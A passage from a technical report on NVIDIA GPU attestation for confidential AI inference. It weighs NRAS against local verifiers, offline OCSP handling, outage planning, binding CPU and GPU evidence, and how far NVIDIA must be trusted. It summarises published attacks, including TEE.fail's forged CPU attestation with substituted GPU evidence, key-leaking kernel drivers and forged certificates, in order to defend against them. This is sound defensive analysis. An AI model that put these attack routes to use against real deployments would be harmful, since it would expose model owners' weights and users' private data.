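NVIDIA explains this label by saying that NRAS uses NVIDIA's cloud services for "comprehensive verification". But the local verifier also checks the certificates, signatures and measurements, and NVIDIA doesn't name an attack that only NRAS would stop. Elsewhere, NVIDIA says that hosting the manifests itself has the advantage of isolating them from customer infrastructure. A local verifier that uses the RIM service gets the same benefit, and NVIDIA's signatures protect the manifests wherever the customer stores them.

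The label is justified if the alternative is a verifier in a rented VM whose CPU evidence nobody checks, because the host operator can replace that verifier but can't alter NRAS or sign a token with NVIDIA's key.

Using NRAS is much harder to justify if the alternative is a verifier on the company's own key server. The host operator can't reach that server either, and the verifier uses the same manifests and OCSP responses as NRAS. The company can inspect the verifier's source code and compile it. It also doesn't have to rely on the key that signs NRAS tokens. A thief with that key could forge a passing result for any GPU, which would fool companies that accept NRAS tokens but not one that checks the GPU's evidence directly. Both arrangements still require trust in NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values.

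NRAS has a practical advantage because NVIDIA maintains it. A company running its own verifier has to install updates and avoid unsafe settings. For example, NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* lets customers turn off the OCSP nonce check or accept manifests whose certificates are on hold. A small team might make fewer mistakes with NRAS, but for a company with the staff to maintain its own verifier, the "Most Secure" label is a poor reason to choose NRAS.

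### Working without an internet connection

One developer set up an H200 with Intel's TDX on an air-gapped network (one with no internet connection). Attestation with the local verifier failed when its OCSP request timed out. The developer found that the verifier needed access to both the RIM and OCSP services, and asked whether the GPU could be attested offline.

Manifests are fairly easy to provide. NVIDIA's *RIM Store* says that the C++ SDK can read them from a local folder, so staff can download the files elsewhere and copy them to the machine.

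The complete example in NVIDIA's configuration guide opens a local manifest folder but never passes it to the code that performs attestation. That code would presumably use the default source instead, which could be NVIDIA's online service. A longer example in NVIDIA's user guide passes both the manifest folder and the OCSP client to the verifier, so it is the better one to copy.

OCSP responses are harder to provide because they expire (after 24 hours in NVIDIA's sample). The SDK's documentation doesn't describe a way to load them from a folder. The SDK's OCSP cache can reuse a response the verifier has already fetched, which helps during a short network interruption but not on a machine that has never been online.

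A customer can instead run an internal server that supplies recent OCSP responses and give its address to `nvattest` with the `--ocsp-url` option. The signatures still protect the responses from changes, but the customer has to turn off the OCSP nonce check, as with any stored response.

The command-line option is safer than an environment variable here, because NVIDIA's documentation gives the variable two different names: `NVAT_OCSP_BASE_URL` in the configuration guide and `NVAT_OCSP_RESPONSE_BASE_URL` on the page about the OCSP client. If a customer sets the wrong one, the verifier may still try to connect to NVIDIA's server.

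NVIDIA promotes Trust Outpost for air-gapped systems, but its cached OCSP responses would soon expire without updates. Either Trust Outpost needs an occasional connection to NVIDIA or someone has to carry in new data. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its public documentation which method Trust Outpost uses or how often it needs updates.

If only the GPU servers are isolated, the company may not need a cache. The VM can send its evidence over an internal network to a key server with internet access, which can contact the RIM and OCSP services. This wouldn't help at a site where no machine is allowed to connect to the internet.

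In *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, another user asked NVIDIA to document a supported offline procedure, including how often to refresh cached data and who should control the cache. In the rented data center, the company that owns the weights should control it, because a host operator who controlled it could keep supplying old "good" responses until they expired.

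NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows a local cache in place of a connection to NVIDIA, and one of its negative tests uses expired verification data. A company using a cache should run this test before production to confirm that the key server does not release a key when the data has expired.

If a cloud provider runs the cache for its customers, NVIDIA's terms require it to publish how often it refreshes the data and to tell customers promptly about revocations. The provider also can't prevent customers from using NVIDIA's services directly, so a customer that considers the published interval too long can send its own OCSP requests.

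## What a passing result does not prove

When a GPU passes attestation, the company with the encrypted weights might reason as follows:

1. The GPU is genuine, because its certificates lead to NVIDIA's root.
2. Its firmware is approved, because the measurements match the manifests.
3. The report is fresh, because it contains the nonce.
4. Therefore the weights will be safe on this machine.

The first three statements can be true while the fourth is false. Approved firmware can have flaws, but even with perfect firmware the argument needs several more premises:

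| Further premise | What can support it |
|---|---|
| The GPU is in confidential mode | Checks by trusted software in the VM |
| The kernel driver is unmodified | The CPU's measurements of the VM |
| The intended program will receive the weights | The CPU's measurements, and a policy enforced inside the VM |
| The GPU that signed the report is attached to this VM | CPU and GPU evidence tied together |
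| The CPU isolates the VM and reports on it truthfully | Trust in Intel or AMD, and physical security |

A passing result does not by itself prove that a GPU is in confidential mode, because NVIDIA's C++ SDK can also attest GPUs outside that mode. GPUs also have a development mode, which keeps encryption on but allows access to the performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that someone could use these counters to infer what the GPU is doing. Intel's sample token for Blackwell GPUs has no claim that names the mode.

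In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested H100s with Intel confidential VMs on Google Cloud. Software in the VM confirmed that confidential mode was on and development mode was off before it attested the GPU. Those checks are reliable only if the software in the VM, which includes NVIDIA's kernel driver, is reliable.

### The unmeasured kernel driver

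A GPU can pass attestation while the VM runs a modified kernel driver, as the developer in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* discovered. The driver runs on the CPU, so the GPU has no copy of it to measure. CENSUS describes the attestation report's coverage the same way.

The driver holds the keys that protect traffic between the CPU and GPU. A malicious driver could leak those keys to the host operator, who could then decrypt model weights as they passed through the bounce buffer. The GPU would still pass attestation, and the link would still be encrypted.

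Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the kernel in the confidential VM must check the signatures of drivers that want direct access to hardware. But a host operator can start the VM from a different image, with a kernel that skips this check. The company therefore needs evidence from the CPU about which kernel started.

Intel's TDX records one measurement of the VM's initial firmware and has four more registers for later stages of startup. To test whether a customer could work out the correct values in advance, CENSUS packed an Ubuntu kernel, its startup files and its boot options into a single file and ran it on Google Cloud. CENSUS predicted one of the four registers exactly, but didn't try to predict the first, which it considered harder. It could also reproduce the firmware measurement with a Google tool, although part of that firmware's source code remains opaque.

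A customer can therefore check much of the startup process, but a driver installed afterwards may not be measured. In CENSUS's test environment, a script installed the NVIDIA driver when the VM first booted. A company that wants the CPU's evidence to cover the driver should build the driver into the VM image and protect the disk with a feature such as dm-verity, which uses one hash to represent the whole protected disk. If the measured boot options include that hash, Linux will refuse to read an altered driver file.

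### No record of the model or program

The GPU claims do not identify the process, container or model running at a given time, which another forum user had asked about (*Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*). Intel's sample token lists the chip as GB100, the driver as 590.48.01 and the VBIOS as 97.00.D9.00.35. Those values would be the same whether the GPU was running the company's inference server or a program that sent the weights to someone else.

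The gap also affects people who use a model on someone else's server. A provider could advertise a large model and run a cheaper one on the same GPU, and the GPU claims would look no different.

The CPU's evidence can identify the workload if the workload is part of the VM image. TDX also has a field, `tdx_mrownerconfig`, where the VM's owner can put an identifier for a workload's configuration. In the sample token from Kostal and colleagues, this field is all zeros, yet the overall status is "affirming". A relying party that cares which program is running has to check for a specific value.

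Containers make this harder, because the VM often starts from a general-purpose image and receives its containers later. The host's management software normally decides which ones to run. In the design in NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide for confidential containers, an agent inside the VM enforces a fixed policy on commands from the host. For example, the agent can block an operator from opening a command line inside a running container. *C8s* (2026), a confidential version of the container manager Kubernetes, also enforces a policy on containers and verifies the GPU's evidence alongside the CPU's measurement.

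An unmodified agent with a permissive policy would run whatever the host requested. The company therefore has to check the policy as well as the agent, and the CPU's evidence must cover both.

Measured software in the VM can identify a model by hashing the weights file before loading it and adding the hash to one of the CPU's runtime registers. Software can add entries to these registers but can't erase earlier ones while the VM is running. This could give the forum user a record of what the VM loaded, provided the software recorded every load, but it wouldn't show that the software was safe.

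### A fresh report from another machine's GPU

A nonce shows when a GPU signed a report, but not where the GPU was. If the host operator forwards the nonce to a genuine H100 in another building, the report will have a valid signature, approved measurements and the right nonce, even if the rented machine has no confidential GPU.

NRAS tokens include a unique identifier for each GPU, but a company renting a server usually doesn't know which GPU should be in it. It could ask the data center's operator for a list, but the operator is the party that attestation is supposed to guard against.

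Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated this kind of substitution in *TEE.fail*. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they gained the ability to forge CPU attestation for an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. They then tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in confidential VMs, and used another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. Two applications built on dstack, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed GPU attestation while running without any hardware protection.

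The GPU's evidence was genuine, but the researchers had to forge the CPU's because dstack relies on it to show which software is in the VM. Sound CPU evidence would have exposed the missing protection. A customer who checks only the GPU's evidence lacks this safeguard and could accept a report from another machine even if nobody had broken the CPU.

NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a detailed response to this finding.

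### Tying the two reports together

Intel describes a GPU on its own as "not a complete TEE" (trusted execution environment) and recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together. But a token with two passing results doesn't necessarily show that the two devices are in the same machine, even if both results use the same nonce, since a host operator could send that nonce to two machines. The party relying on the token also needs software it trusts inside the VM to collect the GPU's evidence, and a CPU report that covers that evidence.

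Here is one way to do it. The key server sends a nonce *n*. The VM creates a new key pair with public key *p*, and obtains evidence *G* from its GPU using the same nonce. It then computes a hash of all three:

R = H(n ‖ p ‖ G)

The symbol ‖ means joining the values end to end. The VM asks the CPU for a signed report containing *R* and the VM's measurements, *M*. On TDX, the VM can put *R* in a 64-byte field, which is the size of a SHA-512 hash.

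The key server makes four checks before it releases anything:

- The CPU's signature and certificates are valid.
- *M* matches a VM image that the company has approved, including its kernel driver.
- *R* matches the hash that the key server computes from *n*, *p* and *G*.
- *G* passes GPU attestation and contains *n*.

It then encrypts the weights' decryption key with *p*, so only this VM can read it. If the host operator replaces *G* with another GPU's evidence, *R* no longer matches. The operator can't get a new report from the CPU on the approved VM with a different *R*, because only software inside that VM can choose *R*. A modified VM could choose *R*, but would have a different *M*.

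The approved software must also confirm that the GPU that signed *G* is the one with which the driver negotiated its keys. Otherwise the report could describe one device while the weights went to another.

CENSUS built a version of this with two nonces, because Intel's combined attestation didn't yet work on Google Cloud in April 2025. A server in the VM creates a certificate, and the CPU's report includes the certificate's hash and the client's nonce. After checking that report, the client opens an encrypted connection to the server, confirms that the server presents the same certificate, and requests GPU attestation over it. The server picks the GPU's nonce, so the client relies on the measured server to ensure that the GPU's report is fresh. With a single nonce, the client could check the report's freshness directly.

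The July 2026 version of the draft by Kostal and colleagues has an optional claim, `ear_all_submods_bound`, for the result of such a check. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on whether the verifier could prove that all the components belong together. A key server should require "true" and refuse a token without the claim.

The draft also assumes that the set of components stays the same after the VM starts. Attaching another GPU to a running VM would break that assumption, so the platform has to block it. The token describes only the moment the VM collected the evidence, so a company that permits later changes needs to repeat the attestation after each one.

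### What the CPU's evidence assumes

All of this depends on *M* being true. Someone who can forge CPU reports can claim any measurements and any value of *R*, and attach genuine evidence from a GPU in any location.

The CPU must also keep the host out of the VM after attestation. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, and conclude that compromising the confidential VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. CPU makers can fix many of these flaws with updates, so the key server should check the CPU's security status and reject machines that lack important updates.

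Updates won't fix the weakness behind TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update couldn't change the memory encryption of existing CPUs, and the researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel (2025) said it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations.

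These positions conflict with NVIDIA's goal of stopping interposers on both PCIe and memory connections, which Nertney and Mandakolathur set out two months before Intel and AMD responded. NVIDIA can encrypt the PCIe traffic, but the CPU protects its own memory. As long as Intel and AMD exclude these attacks, NVIDIA can't stop memory interposers by itself.

The customer also has to trust the CPU maker's software. CENSUS rebuilt one of Intel's attestation components from source code and confirmed that its measurement matched. Intel offered no equivalent for the TDX module, which isolates the VMs, so CENSUS could not verify that module's measurement in the same way.

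A company renting GPUs therefore still has to consider who can physically reach the server. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that the machine is in a secure cloud facility, or releasing secrets only to specific CPUs known to be in one. The second option works with joint attestation because the token Kostal and colleagues propose includes an identifier for the physical platform, which the key server could check against a list of approved machines. Before adding a machine to the list, the company would need assurance that nobody had already extracted its keys, and it would have to trust the facility's staff not to extract them later.

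## What happens when NVIDIA's services are unreachable

A GPU that has passed attestation and received its model weights can keep working without NVIDIA's servers, because the weights are in memory and the GPU and the confidential VM already share the keys for their encrypted link. If all three services went offline, people using a running model would probably notice nothing at first. Problems would start when another machine needed the decryption key, because the company's key server releases it only after a fresh attestation.

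### What stops and what continues

The effect on new attestations depends on which service fails and who runs the verifier:

| Service down | Company using NRAS | Company running its own verifier |
|---|---|---|
| NRAS | No new results | No effect |
| RIM service | Failure, unless NRAS has cached the manifests | Works if the company has saved the manifests |
| OCSP service | Failure, unless NRAS has cached valid responses | Works for up to a day on cached responses, without the nonce check |

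NVIDIA doesn't publish what NRAS caches, so customers can't tell how long it would keep working if the other two services failed. NRAS also connects to an access management service that authenticates callers, and that service could fail too.

An Intel Trust Authority customer who requests a joint CPU and GPU attestation gets no token while NRAS is down, even though Intel can check the CPU evidence itself. Intel warns that the nonce may expire during a long delay and recommends that client software retry. If the nonce has expired, the retry needs a new nonce and new evidence.

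Without NVIDIA's servers, a new confidential VM can still boot, and its driver can open an encrypted session with the GPU. Google Cloud tells customers to set the GPU to its ready state after each reboot with the command `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`. Software in the VM could run this command during an outage and start using an unverified GPU, but it couldn't decrypt the weights without the key.

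Restarting a program can also require a key. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, each pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) runs in its own confidential VM and requests the key at startup. Replacing a pod therefore requires a new attestation, even if the same program was running on the same GPUs a minute earlier.

Administrators can also force a restart by accident. Google Cloud warns that restarting `nvidia-persistenced`, a background program that keeps the driver loaded, can break the secure connection and require a reboot. NVIDIA warns that if someone sets the ready state to 0 after attestation, the driver won't load until they reset the whole VM. During an outage, either mistake could put a working machine out of service until NVIDIA's services recover.

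Repeated GPU attestation makes jobs that are already running vulnerable to outages. A reply in the forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* recommends attesting occasionally from inside the VM. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system that collects evidence about running software every 60 seconds by default and revokes trust if none arrives for twice that long. The relying party could then block traffic to the machine or withdraw its access to keys.

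If a company required a new NRAS token for each of those reports, an outage of just over two minutes could stop healthy jobs. The draft doesn't require this, because its hardware checks happen mainly at startup. A company can monitor its software every minute and attest its GPUs much less often.

### A cluster that scales up during an outage

In this invented example, a company serves its model from ten machines, each able to handle 100 requests per second. Software called an autoscaler adds machines as demand rises. The company uses NRAS as its only GPU verifier.

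| Time | Event | Requests per second | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | NRAS stops responding | 800 | 1,000 |
| 9:30 | Demand rises and the autoscaler starts two more machines | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 10:00 | One of the original machines crashes and reboots | 1,200 | 900 |
| 11:00 | NRAS recovers | 1,200 | 900 |
| 11:10 | Three waiting machines receive keys and finish loading the weights | 1,200 | 1,200 |

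At 9:30, Kubernetes finds two suitable machines and starts a confidential VM on each. The VMs request the key, receive nonces and return their evidence. The CPU evidence passes, but the request to NRAS times out, so the key server does not release the key. The two VMs occupy expensive GPUs without serving any requests, and the cluster rejects a sixth of its requests, then a quarter after the reboot at 10:00.

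The rebooted machine has the same firmware as when it passed attestation the day before, but the key server can't rely on that because a host operator could have changed the firmware during the reboot.

The company could have reduced the damage by keeping two spare machines attested and loaded with the weights. These machines would have met the demand at 9:30 and cut the later shortfall from 300 requests per second to 100, but the company would have paid for idle GPUs every day. A cheaper precaution is to suspend software updates, planned reboots and the automatic removal of machines as soon as attestation starts failing. If an autoscaler shuts down a machine during a brief lull, the machine can't return to service until NRAS recovers.

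### The 99% target

NVIDIA (2025) sets a monthly availability target of 99% for its attestation services in a service agreement dated November 5, 2025. In a 30-day month, the services can be down for 7.2 of the 720 hours and still meet the target. The two-hour outage in the example is well within that allowance.

NVIDIA checks availability every 15 minutes and ignores gaps shorter than that. In an extreme case, a service that failed for 14 minutes of every hour would be down for 168 hours in a 30-day month, and none of that time would count. A deployment that revoked trust after two minutes without a response could therefore lose running jobs in an outage that NVIDIA does not count as downtime.

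NVIDIA also excludes planned and unplanned maintenance, cyberattacks, suspensions it imposes under its contract, outages that don't affect the customer, and failures of DNS (the system that translates internet names into addresses).

NVIDIA counts the attestation service as available when its health endpoint, a web address that monitoring software can query, gives a "non-500 response". Code 500 is the standard web response for an internal server error. NVIDIA probably means to count related codes, such as 503 for an unavailable service, as failures too, but the agreement doesn't specify this.

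The health endpoint can respond normally while attestations fail, for example because the RIM service lacks a manifest for the customer's VBIOS version or the OCSP responder's certificate has expired. NRAS might also reject a client for sending too many requests, normally with code 429. According to NVIDIA, since January 2025 the NRAS health endpoint has provided details about the services NRAS depends on, but the release notes don't specify whether the endpoint returns an error code when one of those services is down.

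The agreement also doesn't specify whether NRAS, the RIM service and the OCSP service must each reach 99% availability. If each were available 99% of the time and their failures were independent, an attestation that needed all three would be possible 97.03% of the time (0.99³), leaving about 21 hours of outages in a 30-day month.

A company can measure availability better by testing attestation directly. NRAS accepts old evidence sent with its old nonce, so a monitoring program could submit the same saved evidence every few minutes and check that NRAS still returns a passing result. The key server would still reject that result for a real request.

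The agreement covers customers who have a commercial license. NVIDIA aims to find a resolution to a critical problem within 24 hours of classifying it as critical, but doesn't guarantee this. If availability falls below 99%, the customer has two months from the start of the incident to file a claim describing what happened and for how long. The only remedy is a credit for the length of the interruption, rounded up to the next hour, which the customer can use only to extend their current subscription.

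### The public incident record

NVIDIA's status page lists NRAS, the RIM service and the OCSP service as separate components of NGC, its cloud platform. On June 10, 2025, NVIDIA reported on that page that a problem had affected "NGC services" for two hours and 40 minutes, but it did not say which services.

Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History*, a third-party record based on the status page, lists 14 incidents between July 17, 2025 and April 29, 2026, totaling 70 hours and 53 minutes. None of the three attestation services appears in any of the incident entries. Nine of the incidents, including the longest at almost 23 hours, affected Cloud Functions, a product for running software on NVIDIA's cloud.

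Two of the other incidents, each lasting just over an hour, affected "NGC Core Services". Customers create their attestation keys through NGC, so a failure there might prevent them from making a new key. NVIDIA doesn't document whether NRAS also needs these core services to process a request.

This record is reasonable evidence that NVIDIA didn't announce a long outage of the attestation services in those nine months, but much weaker evidence that attestation always worked. NVIDIA decides which incidents to post, and a problem limited to one customer or firmware version might never appear. Pingoru says its list covers two years, but the list omits the June 10, 2025 incident, so it probably doesn't go back that far.

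Even a complete record would be too short to show that outages are rare, because only 286 days separate the first listed incident from the last. If outages occur at random at a constant rate of almost four a year (three per 286 days), there is still a 5% chance of seeing none in that time, so the record can't rule out several outages a year.

### API keys and licenses

A company can also lose access while the services are working for everyone else. NVIDIA announced that it would require API keys, which identify the caller, from August 15, 2025, and warned that it would rate-limit requests without a valid key after that date. This implies that NVIDIA would still process some of them.

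Later documentation doesn't settle whether NVIDIA's attestation services require a service key. NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation* describes a key as "required" for all three services. Intel's documentation from June 2026 still treats the NRAS key as optional, but warns that without one, NRAS may throttle requests and doesn't guarantee availability. NVIDIA still lets anyone list the RIM service's manifest identifiers without a key.

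NRAS seems to rate-limit callers without a key instead of refusing them. A company might not notice the limit while testing one machine, and then hit it when a whole cluster restarts after a power cut, so it should treat the key as mandatory in production.

An expired key can cause an outage, because NVIDIA may throttle or reject the customer's requests. Customers choose the expiration period when they create the key, and NVIDIA displays the full key only once. Old software can also cause an outage, because customers using nvTrust have needed version 2.6.2 or later to present their keys since August 2025.

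NVIDIA sets no availability target for developers who use the services for free. In its January 2025 terms, NVIDIA (2025) provided the research version "as is", with no support or service agreement, and prohibited its use in production.

The target doesn't apply to commercial customers while they have an overdue payment. Under the current terms, NVIDIA can also audit a customer's usage records, which the customer must keep for at least three years after the subscription ends. A company that gets attestation through Intel or a cloud provider should check whose license and API key cover its requests, because it may have no claim against NVIDIA.

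### Refusing or proceeding

When an attestation can't finish, the key server can either refuse to release the key (*failing closed*) or release it anyway (*failing open*). NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* recommends failing closed. In one test, the verification data is missing or out of date, and attestation must fail before the server releases any key. In another, the key service is down, and the workload must stop with an error that helps the operator find the cause.

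There are also several options between a full attestation and none:

| Key server's choice | What the company gives up | Who bears the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the key | New capacity until the service recovers | The company and users who lose service |
| Use saved manifests with current OCSP responses | Any recent corrections to the manifests | The company, if a machine fails unnecessarily |
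| Use saved OCSP responses that are still valid | News of revocations, for up to a day | The weights' owner and users who send private data |
| Treat a missing OCSP response as "good" | All news of revocations | The same people, for as long as the outage lasts |
| Accept an old NRAS token | Any evidence of the GPU's current state | The same people, from the first key release |

An old token is much more dangerous than an old OCSP response, because the host operator could have replaced the GPU's firmware since NRAS issued the token. A verifier that uses a saved OCSP response still checks a new report from the GPU, and would miss only a certificate revocation from the past day.

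Proceeding without attestation could also cost far more than refusing keys. Suppose refusing keys during an outage costs the company $50,000 in lost sales, while a leak of its weights would cost $500 million. Proceeding is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 50,000 ÷ 500,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. Such a low estimate would be hard to justify, because an attacker who knew that the key server failed open could cause the outage on purpose. The calculation also omits the harm to users whose private prompts might leak and who probably had no say in the decision.

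The key server should refuse to release the keys for valuable weights when it has no current GPU attestation result. If NRAS is down, it can switch to a verifier on the same server without weakening its checks, provided the company has installed and tested one beforehand. That verifier can also use saved manifests.

Accepting saved OCSP responses can be reasonable for a less valuable model if the company collected the responses itself, they haven't expired, and the host operator can't block the key server's connection to NVIDIA. If the operator can block that connection, they can make the key server use saved responses whenever they want, so the company should keep requiring a fresh response.

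## What NVIDIA must be trusted to do honestly

An answer from NVIDIA's services can be prompt, correctly signed and false. NVIDIA has six roles in GPU attestation, and each could go wrong through a mistake, a stolen key or a government order. The table gives hypothetical examples:

| Role | Mistake | Stolen key | Legal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A design flaw lets attackers read a GPU's identity key | A thief copies identity keys during manufacture | NVIDIA builds a backdoor into a future chip |
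| Firmware author | Firmware has an exploitable bug | A thief signs malicious firmware | NVIDIA signs firmware that leaks data |
| Certificate authority | NVIDIA certifies a test device as a finished GPU | A thief certifies a key that no GPU holds | NVIDIA certifies a key for an intelligence agency |
| Publisher of reference values | A manifest contains a wrong value | A thief signs a manifest for altered firmware | NVIDIA gives one customer a special manifest |
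| Source of revocation answers | NVIDIA revokes the wrong certificate | A thief signs "good" for a revoked certificate | NVIDIA leaves a compromised certificate in force |
| Operator of the verifier | A bug in NRAS passes bad evidence | A thief signs passing tokens | NVIDIA passes one particular machine |

Some of these failures would expose model weights only in combination. A thief with the firmware signing key could get a GPU to run malicious code, but the code's hash wouldn't match any manifest unless the code ran early enough in the boot process to falsify its own measurement. A thief with only a manifest signing key could sign a manifest that matches malicious firmware, but the GPU won't run firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed.

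A stolen certificate authority key is more dangerous because it is enough by itself. The thief could certify a key for a program that imitates a GPU and have a cooperating host operator attach that program to the company's confidential VM. The VM's unmodified driver would then negotiate encryption keys with the program and send it the weights. Sound CPU evidence wouldn't reveal the attack, since the VM would be running the software the company approved.

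NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published where it keeps the authority keys for GPUs. For its network switch trays, it describes a root authority in an internal service, a second authority at headquarters, and further authorities for each manufacturing facility, which certify individual devices. If the GPU authorities have a similar layout, a thief could target keys at several sites.

### Which failures a customer could detect

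A company has three possible defenses. It can check evidence with a local verifier on its own server, keep dated copies of manifests and compare them with other customers' copies, or rely on independent experts who have reviewed the firmware.

| Failure | Local verification | Archived manifests | Independent firmware review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a key outside any GPU | Only if NVIDIA's OCSP responder has no record of the certificate | No | No |
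| Manifest approving harmful firmware | No, the measurements match | Preserve evidence for later, but don't show the harm | Yes, if reviewers examine that exact build and find the problem |
| Different manifests for different customers | No, every copy has a valid signature | Yes, if customers compare copies | Only if reviewers receive the special build |
| False "good" | No | No | No |
| False "revoked" | No, the verifier just reports the revocation | No | No, though a clean review might raise doubts |
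| False pass from NRAS | Yes, if it checks the same evidence | Help to repeat the check later | No |

Local verification reliably exposes only the false NRAS token, because a local verifier starts from the same NVIDIA certificates, manifests and OCSP responses.

The false certificate is the hardest to detect. If a thief issued it without NVIDIA's knowledge, the OCSP responder might return "unknown", and the verifier would then reject it. If NVIDIA issued it under a legal order, the responder would presumably return "good". A company that always uses the same machines could record their GPU identifiers and refuse any new ones. This would stop an impostor added later, but not one already present when the company made its list.

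A false "revoked" status stops a company from starting new machines, though it doesn't expose any weights. A government could therefore use one to shut down a particular customer. Customers running the same driver could ask each other whether their manifests had also been revoked, but each GPU's certificate is unique, so its owner has no one to compare with.

### Does using NVIDIA's verifier add trust?

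A customer might defend the use of NRAS with this argument:

1. Anyone who uses an NVIDIA GPU has to trust NVIDIA as its maker.
2. A dishonest chip maker could defeat any verifier.
3. Running the verifier therefore gives NVIDIA no power that it didn't already have.
4. So a customer who relies on NRAS doesn't have to trust NVIDIA any further.

A company renting eight GPUs has to trust NVIDIA as the chip's designer, because it can't do the checks that would make that trust unnecessary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes those checks. Inspectors would have to establish that the design has no backdoors, then strip and scan sample chips, which can have up to 100 layers, to confirm that they match the design.

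According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), nothing in the design of remote attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations for a fake device. They could then get the fake device accepted as genuine, though the survey adds that they couldn't necessarily decrypt the contents of a genuine device that was already running.

The third statement is most convincing given NVIDIA's role as certificate authority. NVIDIA could certify a false key today and use it against a single customer, and a local verifier would accept it. A government able to force NVIDIA to sign a false token could presumably demand a false certificate instead.

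There is also a reasonable case for accepting closed components from a chip maker. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a test of a proprietary Google model on an H100 in Google's cloud, designed to keep the test prompts secret from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. They argue that customers can't avoid trusting Intel or AMD for the lowest layers of CPU firmware, because the same company's root key signs the attestation. They add that these layers are the same for every user, so an operator can't alter them to target one victim.

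The second point applies to code fixed in a GPU at manufacture, but not to NRAS. A backdoor in a chip would take years to deliver and would reach every buyer, any of whom might discover it. NRAS produces a separate answer for each request, and the API keys that customers now create through an account let NVIDIA identify which customer is asking. NVIDIA could therefore send a false token to one company on a single occasion.

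The conclusion fails for a more basic reason, which is that it treats NVIDIA as a single person who is either honest or not. Customers also depend on NVIDIA to keep its keys safe and its software correct, and every additional service is another thing to get right. Let C be the event that a failure in one of NVIDIA's other five roles exposes the weights, and N the event that a failure of NRAS does. The total risk for a company using NRAS is

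P(C or N) = P(C) + P(N and not C).

The last term is zero only if NRAS never fails on its own. For illustration, if the yearly chance of C is 0.1%, the yearly chance of N is 0.3%, and the two are independent, using NRAS raises the total from 0.1% to about 0.4%, even though NVIDIA is equally honest in both cases.

A live signing service can fail in several independent ways. Its signing key must always be available to an online system, whereas an authority can keep a root key offline. Staff must update the software, and some can presumably change what it accepts. NVIDIA lists fixes for security vulnerabilities in three NRAS releases between January and April 2025 but doesn't describe them. In December 2024, NVIDIA changed how NRAS treats pre-release drivers, and verdicts changed for customers who had altered nothing. That change made NRAS stricter, but NVIDIA could loosen a rule in the same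 way.

Like NRAS, the OCSP responder signs answers online, and factory authorities have to certify new devices regularly. But a false "good" from the OCSP responder helps only someone who already has a compromised key, while a false NRAS token lets an attacker use a device with no valid key.

Trask and colleagues accept that the same objection applies to their own project. Google supplied the cloud and the model, and also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, write that this last role "increases the trust placed in it" and list it among the things to improve. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) also treats the hardware vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence as separate things to trust. A customer who uses NRAS relies on NVIDIA for both, which fits poorly with NVIDIA's description of attestation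 as "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic.

The argument therefore works only for a customer whose sole worry is deliberate dishonesty by NVIDIA as a whole. A customer who also worries about theft, bugs or an order served on the team that runs NRAS can verify locally, or require a pass from both NRAS and a local verifier before releasing a key. With both required, a forged token alone can't release a key, but an outage of either verifier blocks new machines. At a minimum, the key server should save the evidence it sends to NRAS, so that the customer can check old verdicts if it later learns of a problem.

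### The attested enclave

NVIDIA says it runs NRAS in a "secure, attested enclave in the cloud", which would address some of these concerns. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's administrators. If the token signing key existed only inside one, an administrator or an intruder on the server couldn't simply copy it. If customers could attest the enclave, they could also check whether it was running the verifier code they expected.

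NVIDIA doesn't appear to give customers a way to do this. It publishes no measurement of the enclave's code and no signed report from the processor, and it doesn't name the enclave technology. The NRAS architecture page, updated in July 2026, consists of a diagram. NVIDIA publishes the keys for checking tokens at an address on the NRAS server, but its documentation for that address doesn't mention any evidence that the private keys are inside an enclave.

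Microsoft shows what such evidence could look like. Its Azure Attestation service, which verifies CPUs and virtual machines, runs its critical operations in an enclave based on Intel's SGX technology. According to Microsoft, a customer can check the enclave as follows:

1. Download the certificate for the key that signs Azure's tokens. It contains a report on the enclave, signed by the hardware.
2. Validate that report locally.
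3. Confirm that the report contains a hash of the token signing key. This ties the key to the enclave.
4. Compare the identity of whoever signed the enclave's code with a value obtained from Microsoft.

Step 4 identifies who signed the code but not the code itself, so Microsoft could still sign a dishonest version. Customers also have to ask Microsoft's support staff for the value. But the first three steps at least let them test the claim that an enclave holds the key, whereas NVIDIA's customers have to take that claim on trust.

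Even if NRAS ran in a fully documented enclave, NVIDIA would still control it unless customers could also inspect the code. NVIDIA writes the verifier and decides when to replace it, so a government could order it to release a version that passes a particular machine that should fail. The enclave would not prevent this, because it would run whichever version NVIDIA released.

### Public logs, reproducible firmware and audits

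A *transparency log* is a public record that its operator can add to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. If NVIDIA logged every GPU manifest and verifiers rejected any that weren't in the log, NVIDIA couldn't give one customer a special manifest without publishing it where anyone could see it.

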